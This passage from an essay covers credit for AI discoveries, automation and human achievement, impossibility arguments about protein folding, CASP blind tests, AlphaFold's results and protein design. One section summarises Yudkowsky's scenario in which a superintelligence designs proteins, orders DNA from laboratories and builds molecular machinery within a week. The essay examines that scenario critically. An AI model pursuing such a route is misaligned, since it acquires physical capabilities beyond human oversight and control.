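For scientific discoveries, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that credit should follow causal intellectual contribution, regardless of who wrote the final paper. An AI system should receive substantial credit if there is evidence that it generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. The last condition alone would be far too broad, because a discovery may also depend on things that make no intellectual contribution, such as the electricity supply.

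Applying this rule requires detailed records, including the prompts, intermediate hypotheses, model outputs and every human intervention. Without them, nobody can tell whether a machine made a discovery or rephrased a human idea. The same problem applies to the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that creative work needs a human author, even when people, models, data and platforms all contribute to it. An author has to be able to defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. Part of the motivation is practical, since without a clear standard for authorship, people who use AI tend to take the full blame for bad work but share the credit for good work with the machine.

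These proposals conflict less than they seem to, because *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* separates credit from legal responsibility. A program could get credit for an idea while a person remains the author and is legally responsible for it.

### Whether machines make human achievements smaller

Lee retired from professional Go in November 2019. He told reporters that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan considers what Lee might have lost.

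Karlan thinks that Lee's lost chance to be the best Go player of all was worth little in itself. If only five people played Go, all of them badly, being the best in the world would hardly matter. Most of the value lies in playing superbly, which Lee could still do. Similarly, nobody thinks less of Usain Bolt because a fighter jet is faster. A critic might reply that people never expected to outrun machines but did regard thinking as uniquely human. That seems a fair description of the shock, but Karlan answers that the value of perfecting a human capacity never depended on humans being the only ones to have it.

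Another worry is that training with machines will make great play too easy to count as an achievement. Karlan replies that players who improve will attempt harder things. Chess engines have been stronger than any human for decades, and the game has become more popular and players have borrowed new openings from the engines.

Karlan takes a third worry more seriously, that people will stop doing these things at all. Before AlphaFold, predicting a protein's shape took skill and ingenuity. Someone could still learn to do it by hand, but universities paid experts because their predictions were useful, and they are unlikely to pay for a pastime. Karlan also fears that only the rich will have access to the best machines for training. He was too pessimistic about Go, where anyone can download KataGo, a free program that plays better than any human. His worry about access is more plausible in fields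 where the best systems are expensive.

### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm apply a similar concern to ordinary jobs. They judge an achievement by the value of what is produced, the person's causal contribution, how much effort, time or commitment they put in, and how voluntarily they acted. No single factor is decisive. They argue that automation tends to weaken the first three, leaving an "achievement gap" where people used to accomplish something through their work.

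When a machine takes over a whole job, people lose the achievements that job made possible. People who keep their jobs may lose out too, depending on what is left for them to do. Those who maintain the machines are like a touring musician's road crew, who are necessary but don't perform. Those who follow a machine's orders, such as Amazon warehouse workers who walk routes an algorithm has planned, fare worse. Supervisors keep more of the creative work, but they too may be unable to claim the results as their own if the system works as AlphaGo did.

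Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that this argument could support two conclusions. The weak one is that some opportunities for achievement will disappear, and the strong one is that there will be fewer opportunities overall. Showing that a gap has opened in one place is enough for the weak conclusion but not for the strong one, which also requires showing that new opportunities don't make up for the loss.

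Scripter describes two ways automation might make new human achievements possible. If software diagnoses cancers, expert diagnosticians lose an achievement, but many less specialised doctors can save patients they would otherwise have lost. Scripter calls this achievement spread. In an achievement swap, automating one task frees people for another. For instance, economists who no longer do long calculations by hand spend more time designing their models.

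One objection is that the doctors' work may become too easy to count as an achievement. Scripter imagines a healer who cures any illness with a touch and agrees that she would achieve nothing by it, but replies that real doctors would still have plenty of difficult work besides diagnosis. This reply holds only as long as machines don't take over that work too. Scripter accepts that the overall balance is an empirical question that philosophy can't answer, so the strong version is neither proven nor refuted. Scripter also doubts that choosing a route was ever much of an achievement for the warehouse worker, and thinks the real loss is autonomy.

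### Accepting the result without crediting the machine

Karlan can consistently accept that AlphaGo beat Lee while doubting that it achieved anything, because whether a result is real and whether the machine achieved it are separate questions. Likewise, the imaginary healer's patients are cured even though she achieves nothing.

Many disputes about AI confuse whether a program's answer is right with whether the program deserves credit for it. If a program makes no effort and understands nothing, that is a reason to withhold credit, but its answer may still be right, and a right answer doesn't show that the program understood it or deserves praise. Biologists can check whether AlphaFold has a protein's shape right by measuring the protein, but they can't use that measurement to decide how to divide the credit among AlphaFold, its designers and the laboratories that supplied its data.

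Luck matters to both claims because a lucky guess earns no credit and, as with Kevin and his vases, gives no reason to trust the next answer.

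## Arguments that a task is impossible, and what they prove

A proof that no machine can do a certain task would remove the need to ask whether a machine's success at it was skill or luck. Researchers have made two arguments of this kind about protein folding. In the 1960s, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein has far too many possible shapes to try them all. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that simplified versions of the folding problem are as hard as some of the hardest problems they know. Levinthal's calculation and the proofs are correct, but AlphaFold can still predict protein structures because neither argument covers what it does.

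### Levinthal's calculation

The textbook version of Levinthal's paradox starts with a chain of 101 amino acids, which has 100 bonds between neighbours. If each bond can take three positions, the chain has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A chain that tried 10^13 shapes a second would need more than 10^27 years to go through them all, about 10^17 times the age of the universe. But according to *La paradoja de Levinthal* by Alas-Guardado, Rojo and Merino, real proteins usually fold within seconds if they are small, and even the largest fold within minutes. Some small ones take only microseconds.

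Levinthal's own figures were more extreme. In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), the notes of a talk, he considered a protein of 150 amino acids, allowed for finer differences of angle, and arrived at 10^300 shapes. He estimated that such a protein has time to try at most about 10^8 of them. He concluded that proteins don't search at random, and suggested that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest. People call the calculation Levinthal's paradox, though he didn't treat it as one. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, noted that people usually cite an earlier paper of his that doesn't contain it.

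Zwanzig and his co-authors calculated how much guidance a chain needs. In their model, each of the 100 bonds switches at random among one right position and two wrong ones, and the wrong positions have slightly higher energy. They measured this energy difference in units of kT, roughly the energy of random heat motion at temperature T.

- With no penalty, each bond is right a third of the time, so all 100 are right together for one part in 3^100 of the time.
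- With a penalty of 2 kT, each wrong position is about 7.4 times less likely than the right one (the factor is e²). A bond is then right 79 per cent of the time, and all 100 are right together for about 4 parts in 10^11 of the time.

The bonds in the model together make tens of billions of changes a second, so at the second figure the fully correct shape turns up about once a second. Without the small bias, the wait would be many times the age of the universe.

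They compared this with an example from Richard Dawkins. A monkey typing at random would need about 10^40 keystrokes to produce a particular 28-character line from *Hamlet*, but only a few thousand if it couldn't change letters that were already right. Their model leaves out almost everything about real proteins, and they said it wasn't meant to explain how any particular one folds. It does show that the enormous number comes from assuming the chain has no preference among its shapes. Levinthal's calculation rules out only a purely random search.

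### Proofs that folding is hard

A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, far more than the number of shapes the textbook protein can take, yet a child can sort the pack in a few minutes. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* (Ngo and Marks, 1992) makes the same point about proteins, that without further analysis nobody could rule out a method much more selective than trying every shape.

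Computer scientists do that analysis by asking how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard problem* (Unger and Moult, 1993) gives the example of an input of size 100 and a computer that takes a million steps a second. If the number of steps grows as the fifth power of the size, the computer finishes in under three hours. If the number doubles with each extra unit of size, the computer needs about 10^16 years. A method counts as fast if its steps grow no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Computer scientists generally believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method that is right on every input, and the proofs about folding depend on that belief.

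To apply this to proteins, researchers needed a precise problem. Physical systems tend to settle into low-energy states, so researchers commonly assumed that a protein's native structure is its lowest-energy shape, and asked how hard that shape is to find.

The best-known simplified version is the HP model, which has only two kinds of bead. H beads are hydrophobic, meaning they avoid water, and P beads are polar and mix with it. The chain lies on a grid, with at most one bead per point and consecutive beads on adjacent points. Two H beads that are adjacent on the grid but not consecutive in the chain form a contact, which lowers the energy by one unit.

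*What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?*, a post from the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, gives the smallest interesting example, the chain H-P-P-H. When the chain is straight, it has no contacts and an energy of 0. When it bends into a square, its two ends come together, making one contact and lowering the energy to −1. On a flat grid, counting rotated copies as the same, the chain has nine possible shapes, and only the square and its mirror image make the contact. Nine shapes are easy to check, but a chain of ten beads has 4,067 and a chain of twenty has more than 80 million.

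Finding the best shape doesn't require checking every possible shape, so the question is whether some cleverer method always finds it quickly. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998) that the HP problem on a flat grid is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton had independently proved the same for a three-dimensional grid a few months earlier.

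Mathematicians prove such results by rewriting a problem they already know to be hard as a folding problem. Unger and Moult started with the problem of placing items in a row so that pairs with a large penalty for being apart end up close together. They turned each item into a bead, put a long stretch of neutral beads between one item and the next, and chose an energy rule that heavily penalises any item that strays from the row. The lowest-energy fold then gives the best arrangement, so a fast method for folding would also solve the original problem quickly. Fraenkel (1993), in *Complexity of protein folding*, used a similar approach to turn a matching problem into one about electrically charged points, in both two and three dimensions.

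One could object that Unger and Moult picked the energy rule to suit their proof, and that nature's rule might be an easy special case. They thought this very unlikely. The 1998 proofs largely remove the objection for simplified models, because the HP rule is fixed in advance and only the sequence can be chosen to suit the proof.

The sequences tailored for these proofs are nothing like proteins. Unger and Moult's recipe turns a puzzle with ten items into a chain of roughly 300 beads, the length of an ordinary protein. Ten items have only about 3.6 million possible orders, which a laptop can try in a moment, so the proof gives no reason to think that chains of 300 beads are hard to solve. Crescenzi and colleagues start from the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once, and their recipe turns a network of ten points into a chain of more than 10^80 beads. This is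 legitimate because the theorem is about how difficulty grows as chains lengthen without limit, but real proteins have limited lengths. Fraenkel also pointed out that a large protein seems to divide into units of up to about 200 amino acids that fold independently.

### Worst cases and natural proteins

An NP-hardness theorem is about the worst case, so a fast method that got every protein in nature right but failed on some artificial sequences would not contradict it.

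People have also made the opposite mistake of arguing that protein folding can't be NP-hard because proteins fold all the time and no known physics solves NP-hard problems quickly. But NP-hardness describes a problem over a whole range of inputs, not a single protein folding in a cell. The protein may also not have found its lowest-energy shape. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point about soap films, which some people had credited with solving an NP-hard problem about the shortest network joining a set of pegs. A film can settle into a longer network, just as a rock can stay in a mountain crevice because it would have to roll uphill before it could reach lower ground.

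*Folding proteins* (1993) reports experiments suggesting that some proteins work in the body in a shape that is not their lowest-energy one. Unger and Moult concluded that physics alone can't guarantee that every possible sequence reaches its lowest-energy shape. They thought most proteins in nature might still do so because of evolution. Natural selection tends to remove mutations that destabilise a protein's working shape, but not those that destabilise a rival shape with no function. Over many generations, the working shape therefore tends to become the one with the lowest energy. Levinthal had already written in *Are there pathways for protein folding?* (1968) that if the folded state did turn out to have the lowest energy, the reason would be biological evolution and not physical chemistry.

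Natural selection may also have made proteins easier to predict. Fraenkel suggested that it keeps only proteins that can fold quickly, and he noted that some proteins made in the laboratory never settle into a stable shape. Levinthal doubted that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would necessarily fold into one particular shape. If they were right, the proteins in living things are a small sample of the possible sequences, and are unusually likely to fold quickly into one stable shape.

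Researchers kept searching for the lowest-energy shapes of proteins after the proofs appeared. Liwo, Lee and colleagues (1999), in *Protein structure prediction by global optimization of a potential energy function*, computed them for five real proteins of 89 to 140 amino acids, using only a search for the minimum energy. Such a search isn't guaranteed to find the minimum, but most useful software has no guarantee of success either.

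Unger and Moult did go too far in their practical advice. They concluded from the absence of a universal method, and from evidence about how real proteins fold, that a successful program would in essence have to copy the pathway that proteins follow. AlphaFold doesn't copy that pathway or run a general search for the lowest energy. It learns from measured structures, and a method that does so can be approximate, work much better on natural proteins than on arbitrary chains, and draw on decades of laboratory work. The theorem doesn't rule out such a method, because it concerns only exact answers for every sequence, computed from the sequence alone.

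### The dispute over whether anyone could have known

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, says that in 2008 he expected a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, to solve protein folding. People asked him how he knew that it was solvable. AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, later solved it. Yudkowsky thinks the doubters' reasoning was at fault. They could always point to the many weak forces that a folding protein has to balance, and to the intermediate stages where a small error might matter, and conclude that no computer could predict the outcome. He says that anyone who trusted such arguments in 2008 would have ruled out AlphaFold, and he makes the same point against people who now doubt that a superintelligence could design molecular machinery.

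The text from the time is Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The passage already appears in a draft dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). In it he imagines a machine that solves the folding problem well enough to write DNA for proteins with particular jobs, orders the DNA from laboratories, and uses the resulting proteins to start building molecular machinery. He guesses that this might take a week once the machine can solve folding. Yudkowsky assumes that folding is solvable without arguing for it. He also describes the scenario as something he had merely thought of, and says that if one path were blocked the machine would choose another.

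Yudkowsky described designing a protein sequence to do a given job, whereas AlphaFold starts from a sequence and predicts its shape. By his own later account, he had argued only that folding would be solvable for specially chosen proteins, which a designer could pick because their folding was easy to predict. His prediction about folding was right but cautious, since AlphaFold did better than that on natural proteins, which he had expected to be harder. The doubters' claims are harder to check because he doesn't name them. AlphaFold proved wrong any who thought protein shapes couldn't be predicted, but it doesn't settle whether the week-long route to molecular machines would work.

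Critics have raised three objections to Yudkowsky's use of AlphaFold. One is that AlphaFold 2 had help from a list of related sequences. When two positions in a protein chain tend to change together across species, they are probably close together in the folded shape. A newly invented protein has no relatives to provide such clues. The objection is a fair description of what AlphaFold 2 was built to do, but it identifies a limit of one program, and his claim was about what could be done at all.

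The objection about design is stronger. AlphaFold 2 could not take a chemical function and return a protein that performs it in the crowded, watery inside of a cell, an ability much closer to what the 2008 scenario needs. But protein design isn't hopeless, since researchers used a program called Rosetta to design a protein with a function never observed in nature in early 2008, more than a decade before AlphaFold 2.

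The third objection concerns Yudkowsky's reason for confidence, which was that evolution had managed it. Evolution improves proteins through small changes. A secure hash is a function that scrambles its input so that changing one letter gives an unrelated output. If folding worked that way, almost every mutation would produce a random new shape, and evolution could never have made a good protein slightly better. So similar sequences must usually have similar shapes.

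Critics reply that evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, and that selection eliminated sequences that failed to fold. The fact that the surviving sequences fold doesn't show that folding in general is easy, or that a computer can predict it with a reasonable amount of computation. Critics add that much of the computation behind AlphaFold's predictions was done during training, so its success on natural proteins is little evidence of how well it would predict sequences unlike any in its training data.

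They are right about folding in general, but Yudkowsky's hash argument doesn't need the general claim. If similar sequences have similar shapes, a program can learn from known proteins and predict the shapes of similar new ones well, which is roughly what happened. But the argument gives no estimate of how much data or computing this would take, so someone relying on it alone in 2008 could reasonably have expected success in 2020 or in 2080.

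Arguments from complexity can still be good ones, despite AlphaFold's success. The designers of Bitcoin, for example, chose a puzzle that they expected nobody to solve faster than by trial and error, because it uses a function that scrambles its input thoroughly. A doubter who can explain why small changes in the input should produce unrelated answers gives a much better reason than one who says only that a task looks complicated.

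### For which inputs, at what accuracy, by what method?

Before accepting that a machine can't do something, it helps to ask exactly what the argument rules out. These three questions would have cleared up most of the confusion about folding, and they apply to other impossibility claims too.

*Protein Design is NP-hard* (Pierce and Winfree, 2002) proves that designing proteins is hard in the same technical sense as folding them. But a designer rarely has to handle every case, and can abandon a difficult target for an easier one that does the same job. The theorem matters most to someone who must succeed at any given target.

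A hard problem can stay hard even when approximate answers are allowed. *Spatial codes and the hardness of string folding problems* shows that, for one family of folding models, even getting within a certain fixed factor of the best score is NP-hard. By 1995, however, computer scientists had found a fast method for the three-dimensional HP model that always achieves at least three-eighths of the best possible number of contacts. Neither result has much bearing on what biologists want, because both measure accuracy by energy, while biologists care how far each atom is from its true position. A shape with three-eighths of the right contacts could look nothing like the real protein. Biologists can also use a prediction without a guarantee, as long as they can check it. In 2020 Fortune reported that the biologist Andrei Lupas had failed for more than a decade to complete one structure from X-ray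 data, then finished the last part in half an hour using AlphaFold's predictions.

An argument that a task is impossible may rule out only some methods of doing it. Levinthal's calculation rules out finding a protein's folded shape by trying shapes at random. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that computers following explicit rules could not match human skill, but his argument left open what a program might learn from examples. Critics often have the methods of their own day in mind, and they may be right about those.

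Even the strongest impossibility proofs have limits of this sort. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof covers every method a computer could use, including any not yet invented. But it applies only to methods that must answer correctly for every program. Software engineers routinely use tools that can prove that a particular program will stop, because those tools are allowed to answer "don't know" for others.

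## Blind tests of predicted protein shapes

AlphaFold predicts a shape for almost any protein sequence but does not guarantee that the shape is correct, so the only way to learn how often it is right is to compare its predictions with structures measured in laboratories. The comparison is worth little if the predictors have already seen the measurements. In the early 1990s researchers reported rapid advances in predicting protein structure, but their methods did much less well in practice. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some of the successes were "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structure.

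The computational biologist John Moult and others started CASP in 1994 to prevent this. Laboratories give it the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not published, or in some cases have not finished measuring. Entrants usually have three weeks to send back up to five predicted structures for each sequence, marking one as their first choice. Independent assessors, who know the entrants only by number, then compare the entries with the measured structures. Assessors can't compete in the part of the contest they judge.

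In 2020, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*). The organisers divided the measured proteins into 96 pieces for scoring and sorted the pieces by difficulty. The easiest had close relatives of known structure, and the hardest, called free-modelling targets, had no detectable relatives of known structure.

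### Scoring a predicted shape

The main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can, then finds the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström of its measured position. It repeats the count for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and the central carbons of neighbouring amino acids are about 3.8 ångströms apart. If 60 per cent of the carbons are within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 90 per cent within 4 and 98 per cent within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) ÷ 4 = 82.

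A small part that is badly wrong lowers the GDT_TS only a little. If a prediction has 90 per cent of a protein exactly right and a loose tail 30 ångströms out of place, its GDT_TS is 90. Its root-mean-square deviation, an older measure that squares each error before averaging, would be about 9.5 ångströms, and a completely wrong shape might score no worse. Lupas and colleagues prefer GDT_TS for this reason.

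On one rough scale, a score around 20 is close to random, and at 50 the chain follows the right overall course. Above 80 the details are increasingly right, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a structure built from laboratory data. CASP's organisers put that last threshold at about 90, because errors in the measurements make a perfect 100 very unlikely. A prediction that scores 92 therefore matches laboratory work only by the organisers' standard.

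### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for sequences related to the one it is given. It lines them up in a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The table shows which positions change together across species and so probably touch. For example, position 20 might carry a positive charge and position 75 a negative one in some species, with the charges swapped in others. The two probably attract each other in the folded protein. The program can also use measured structures of related proteins as templates.

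The table goes into a neural network called the Evoformer, which keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. This pair table comes to hold information about how far apart the positions are in space. In each layer, the network uses each table to update the other. It uses attention, a technique from machine translation that calculates how strongly each entry should affect the others, so positions at opposite ends of the chain can affect each other directly. The network also updates pairs in groups of three, because if position 20 is close to 75 and 75 is close to 110, then 20 and 110 can't be far apart.

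A second network, the structure module, turns the pair table into a position for each atom. It builds an initial structure, then refines it and places the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, 2021). The result goes back through the whole system several times. A final step uses a conventional energy formula to move overlapping atoms apart, which usually changes the structure very little.

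The first AlphaFold, which won at CASP in 2018, used a network to estimate distances between positions in the protein and a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 as a single system, using errors in the final atomic positions to adjust every stage.

AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, an estimate of how closely the predicted distances around it match the true ones. In 2020 DeepMind's team used these scores to rank its five predictions for each protein. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, report that the top-ranked predictions averaged 88.0 on GDT_TS, compared with 87.3 for all five. The gain is small. The scores are more important for showing biologists which parts of a prediction to treat as unknown, which makes it much safer to use a program that comes with no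 guarantee.

### The 2020 results

After the second CASP, in 1996, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016. It resumed when researchers learned to use related sequences to reliably infer which parts of a protein touch, and then trained neural networks to do it better.

The usual way to show AlphaFold 2's advance is to compare average scores on hard targets. CASP gives 52.9 for 2016 and 65.7 for 2018. Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*, give 84.6 for AlphaFold 2 in 2020. These averages cover different things:

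| Year | Predictions counted | Targets | Average GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best from any group | Free modelling | 52.9 |
| 2018 | Best from any group | Free modelling | 65.7 |
| 2020 | Best first choice from any group except AlphaFold 2 | 23 free modelling, 15 borderline | 66.5 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2's first choices | The same 38 | 84.6 |

Taking the best entry for each target overstates how well groups did in the earlier contests, since no single group did that well, but the borderline targets make the 2020 set somewhat easier. The fairest comparison is between the two figures for 2020, which cover the same proteins. AlphaFold 2 led by 18 points, even though the other figure combined the best entries from all other groups. Bouatta and colleagues put DeepMind's median on free-modelling targets at 58.9 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. Its 2020 median over all targets was 92.4.

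GDT_TS ignores side chains, which do much of a protein's chemistry. Kinch and colleagues scored side chains separately on seven hard targets with especially good measurements. AlphaFold 2 averaged 62.6 out of 100, and the next best groups averaged 29.8. AlphaFold 2's score, though much higher, is still compatible with Stephen Curry's complaint that the atomic positions were too imprecise for designing drugs.

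The scores were high enough to make the assessors suspicious. In August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group they knew only as number 427 was close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Andrei Lupas's laboratory offered as a test case a receptor in a microbe's cell membrane, whose structure it had long failed to complete from X-ray data. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have been leaked. X-ray measurements record the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which a sufficiently accurate prediction of the structure can supply. Group 427's predictions, made with AlphaFold 2, were good enough to solve the structure. The other groups' entries mostly had the right overall shape but too many local errors.

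AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, where neighbouring molecules can change their shape, and laboratories had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, which is usually used on proteins in solution. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that for one of those two, the best predictions fitted the raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did. The assessor Daniel Rigden also examined seven targets on which the best predictions were wrong only in small regions. Of the 105 amino acids involved, 64 lay close to a point where neighbouring molecules touch in the crystal, and this contact may have pushed them out of their natural positions. Curry was right that about a third of the predictions missed the threshold for laboratory accuracy, but the measurements caused some of the misses.

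DeepMind's staff also helped the program in a few cases. The most laborious was an RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, with 2,180 amino acids. CASP had set parts of it as separate targets, and the program's prediction for one part scored 16.6 when it worked from that part's sequence alone. The team then predicted the pieces separately, using related sequences found for the whole protein, and used those predictions as templates for the complete chain. Guided only by the confidence scores, they produced an entry for that part that scored 83.3. DeepMind later trained the network on longer stretches of protein, and the new version scored 82.3 without help. Only the first version needed people to supply the right conditions, in Harding and Sharadin's sense.

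### New proteins of a familiar kind

No entrant could have memorised the structures, because nobody had published them. This rules out one of the explanations that Harding and Sharadin considered for Kevin's perfect score with the vases. It doesn't rule out their other explanation, that Kevin relies on a pattern that happens to hold in this batch. A program could likewise use regularities that hold for the proteins laboratories usually measure but not for others.

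A program could score well on newly published protein structures while adding little to what was already known, because new proteins can be very similar to known ones. *Calpha* (2026), which tests a general-purpose language model trained to predict protein structures, used 200 structures published in January and February 2025. Simply using the nearest structure in the training data as the answer, with no prediction, gave an average TM-score of 0.844. The TM-score runs from 0 to 1, and anything above about 0.5 usually means the same overall fold.

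Kinch and colleagues class 48 per cent of the hard targets in CASP's 2020 round as distant relatives of proteins with known structures, 26 per cent as similar in arrangement to known structures, and 26 per cent, or about ten, as new folds. AlphaFold 2 scored 70 or less on only five of the hard targets. Even if all five were new folds, it did well on about half of the new folds, so it can do more than copy the nearest known structure.

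Even the new folds in CASP came from proteins that a laboratory had managed to measure. Bouatta and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 2 is best understood as predicting the form a protein takes in conditions where it is likely to crystallise, because most of its training data came from crystals. A high CASP score is therefore strong evidence that a system will accurately predict other proteins of that sort, but much weaker evidence that it will do so for a protein that keeps changing shape.

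The assessors also score only the coordinates. A correct structure gets the same GDT_TS whether the program modelled the chain's motions, compared the sequence with known proteins or guessed. The score also depends on what the entrant may consult. Zheng (2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on structure prediction in *Dream-Folding-Bench*. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it.

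### The plateau after 2020

At CASP16 in 2024, entrants correctly predicted the overall fold of every target, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. Accuracy on single proteins had hardly improved since 2022. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think this is because most predictions are already as close to the measurements as experimental error allows. Large proteins were the main remaining difficulty. The best score was below 90 for 21 of the 54 protein pieces, and only three of those 21 came from proteins of fewer than 500 amino acids. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) also warns that irregular regions and the effects of mutations remain difficult to predict.

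Complexes of several proteins were much harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found more than 30 per cent of the targets highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Many of these targets paired an antibody with the molecule it attacks. AlphaFold relies mainly on matching evolutionary changes, which are missing in these pairs because an antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history. The group that did best on the antibody targets, led by Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda, generated starting positions with an older physics-based method and then refined them with AlphaFold, but it still scored poorly on three of the eight.

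Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe weaknesses in other areas:

- For RNA, neural networks did no better than older methods, and both did very badly when no related structure was available. The likeliest reason is that laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures, so there is much less to learn from.
- For drug-like molecules attached to proteins, AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, had a median error of just over 1 ångström. That is probably accurate enough for a chemist about half the time.
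- Predictions of how tightly those molecules bind were poor. The organisers then gave entrants the measured structures and let them try again, and the results did not improve. Knowing the shape was evidently not enough.
- Ten targets had more than one distinct shape. The assessors counted five partial successes, and only one of those had reasonably high accuracy.

CASP (2026) describes a "performance plateau", and the organisers chose the categories for the 2026 contest accordingly, concentrating on immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, proteins with several shapes, and single proteins that are still hard to predict. The results came out around the conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, say that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came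 first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs and selects among their answers. The Xinhua report gives only rankings, which don't show whether performance has improved beyond the plateau.

By then DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that some members had left the company and others had moved to different projects or to Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was joining Anthropic. The public database and prediction server remained available.

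Moult was not surprised, having said in 2020 that AlphaFold had largely solved structure prediction. In August 2026 he said that DeepMind had done what it set out to do, but he also spoke of a "whole string" of related problems that were not fully solved, such as how proteins change shape and how molecules bind to them. He thought DeepMind had picked the problem partly because it could clearly show whether it had succeeded. That is a reason to be cautious about extending the result to other parts of biology, where there may be less data and no agreed score.

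### Making the designed protein

A newly designed protein has no experimentally determined structure to compare with a prediction, so researchers test the design by making the protein. This is also a blind test, because nobody knows the result when the designer settles on a sequence. In some ways it is stricter, because the protein has to do a job as well as have the right shape.

In October 2026 ITHome's *AI 系统 RFdiffusion3 能从原子层面设计蛋白质，可在实验中实现预期功能* reported on RFdiffusion3, a program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington and its collaborators. A user specifies where certain atoms must sit for a chemical reaction to work, and the program generates a protein structure around them. The researchers made an enzyme that breaks down paraoxon, a toxic compound, and another that cuts peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Both worked as intended in the laboratory. This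 partly demonstrates the ability that critics of Yudkowsky said AlphaFold 2 lacked, though two enzymes don't show how often such designs work.

A larger set of results covers binders, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. Designers commonly run a structure predictor on each design together with its target and keep the designs with high confidence scores. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (Lu and Huang, 2026) discusses an analysis by Overath and colleagues of 3,766 designed binders that laboratories had made and tested. A large proportion of the designs that AlphaFold 3's scores marked as binders did not bind. Adding physics-based measures helped separate the binders from the rest.

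Lu and Huang's explanation is that structure predictors usually learn only from complexes that exist. Every pair in the training data binds, so the confidence score estimates how accurate the predicted position is, assuming the two proteins bind. The same assumption holds for CASP's targets, because a laboratory can only measure the structure of a complex that forms. A program can therefore do well at CASP without being able to recognise a pair that won't bind. Lu and Huang recommend feeding laboratory results back into the design programs, which would let them learn from failed designs too.

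## Computing the folding process, and the dispute over what was solved

CASP's assessors score only the final positions of a protein's atoms, which don't reveal how the chain reached them. Molecular dynamics is the main way to compute that path. A 2023 Princeton University lecture describes the method in three steps: compute the forces on every atom, use Newton's laws of motion to update each atom's position and velocity, and repeat.

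### The cost of a millisecond

The forces come from a force field, a set of formulas for how strongly atoms attract or repel one another, given their distances, electric charges and bonds. Each time step has to be extremely short because atoms vibrate so fast that the forces soon change. A common choice is 2.5 femtoseconds (2.5 × 10^−15 seconds). Simulating one millisecond of motion then takes 10^−3 ÷ (2.5 × 10^−15) = 4 × 10^11 steps, the figure Rose (2021) gives in *Protein folding* for a simulation of a small protein called BPTI. At a thousand steps a second, that would take almost 13 years. A protein that takes a full second to fold would need a thousand times as many steps.

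Accuracy is also a problem, because a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one. Rose puts the usual difference at 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole, at most the energy of a few hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that help hold a protein in shape. A small error in the force field can make the wrong shape appear the most stable.

A faulty force field can also give the right answer by luck. Most proteins contain coiled stretches called helices, flat ones called sheets, or both, and a force field that exaggerates the stability of helices might still fold a helical protein correctly. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* therefore recommends a stricter test, in which the same force field has to fold at least two proteins with very different structures.

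### Twelve proteins on Anton

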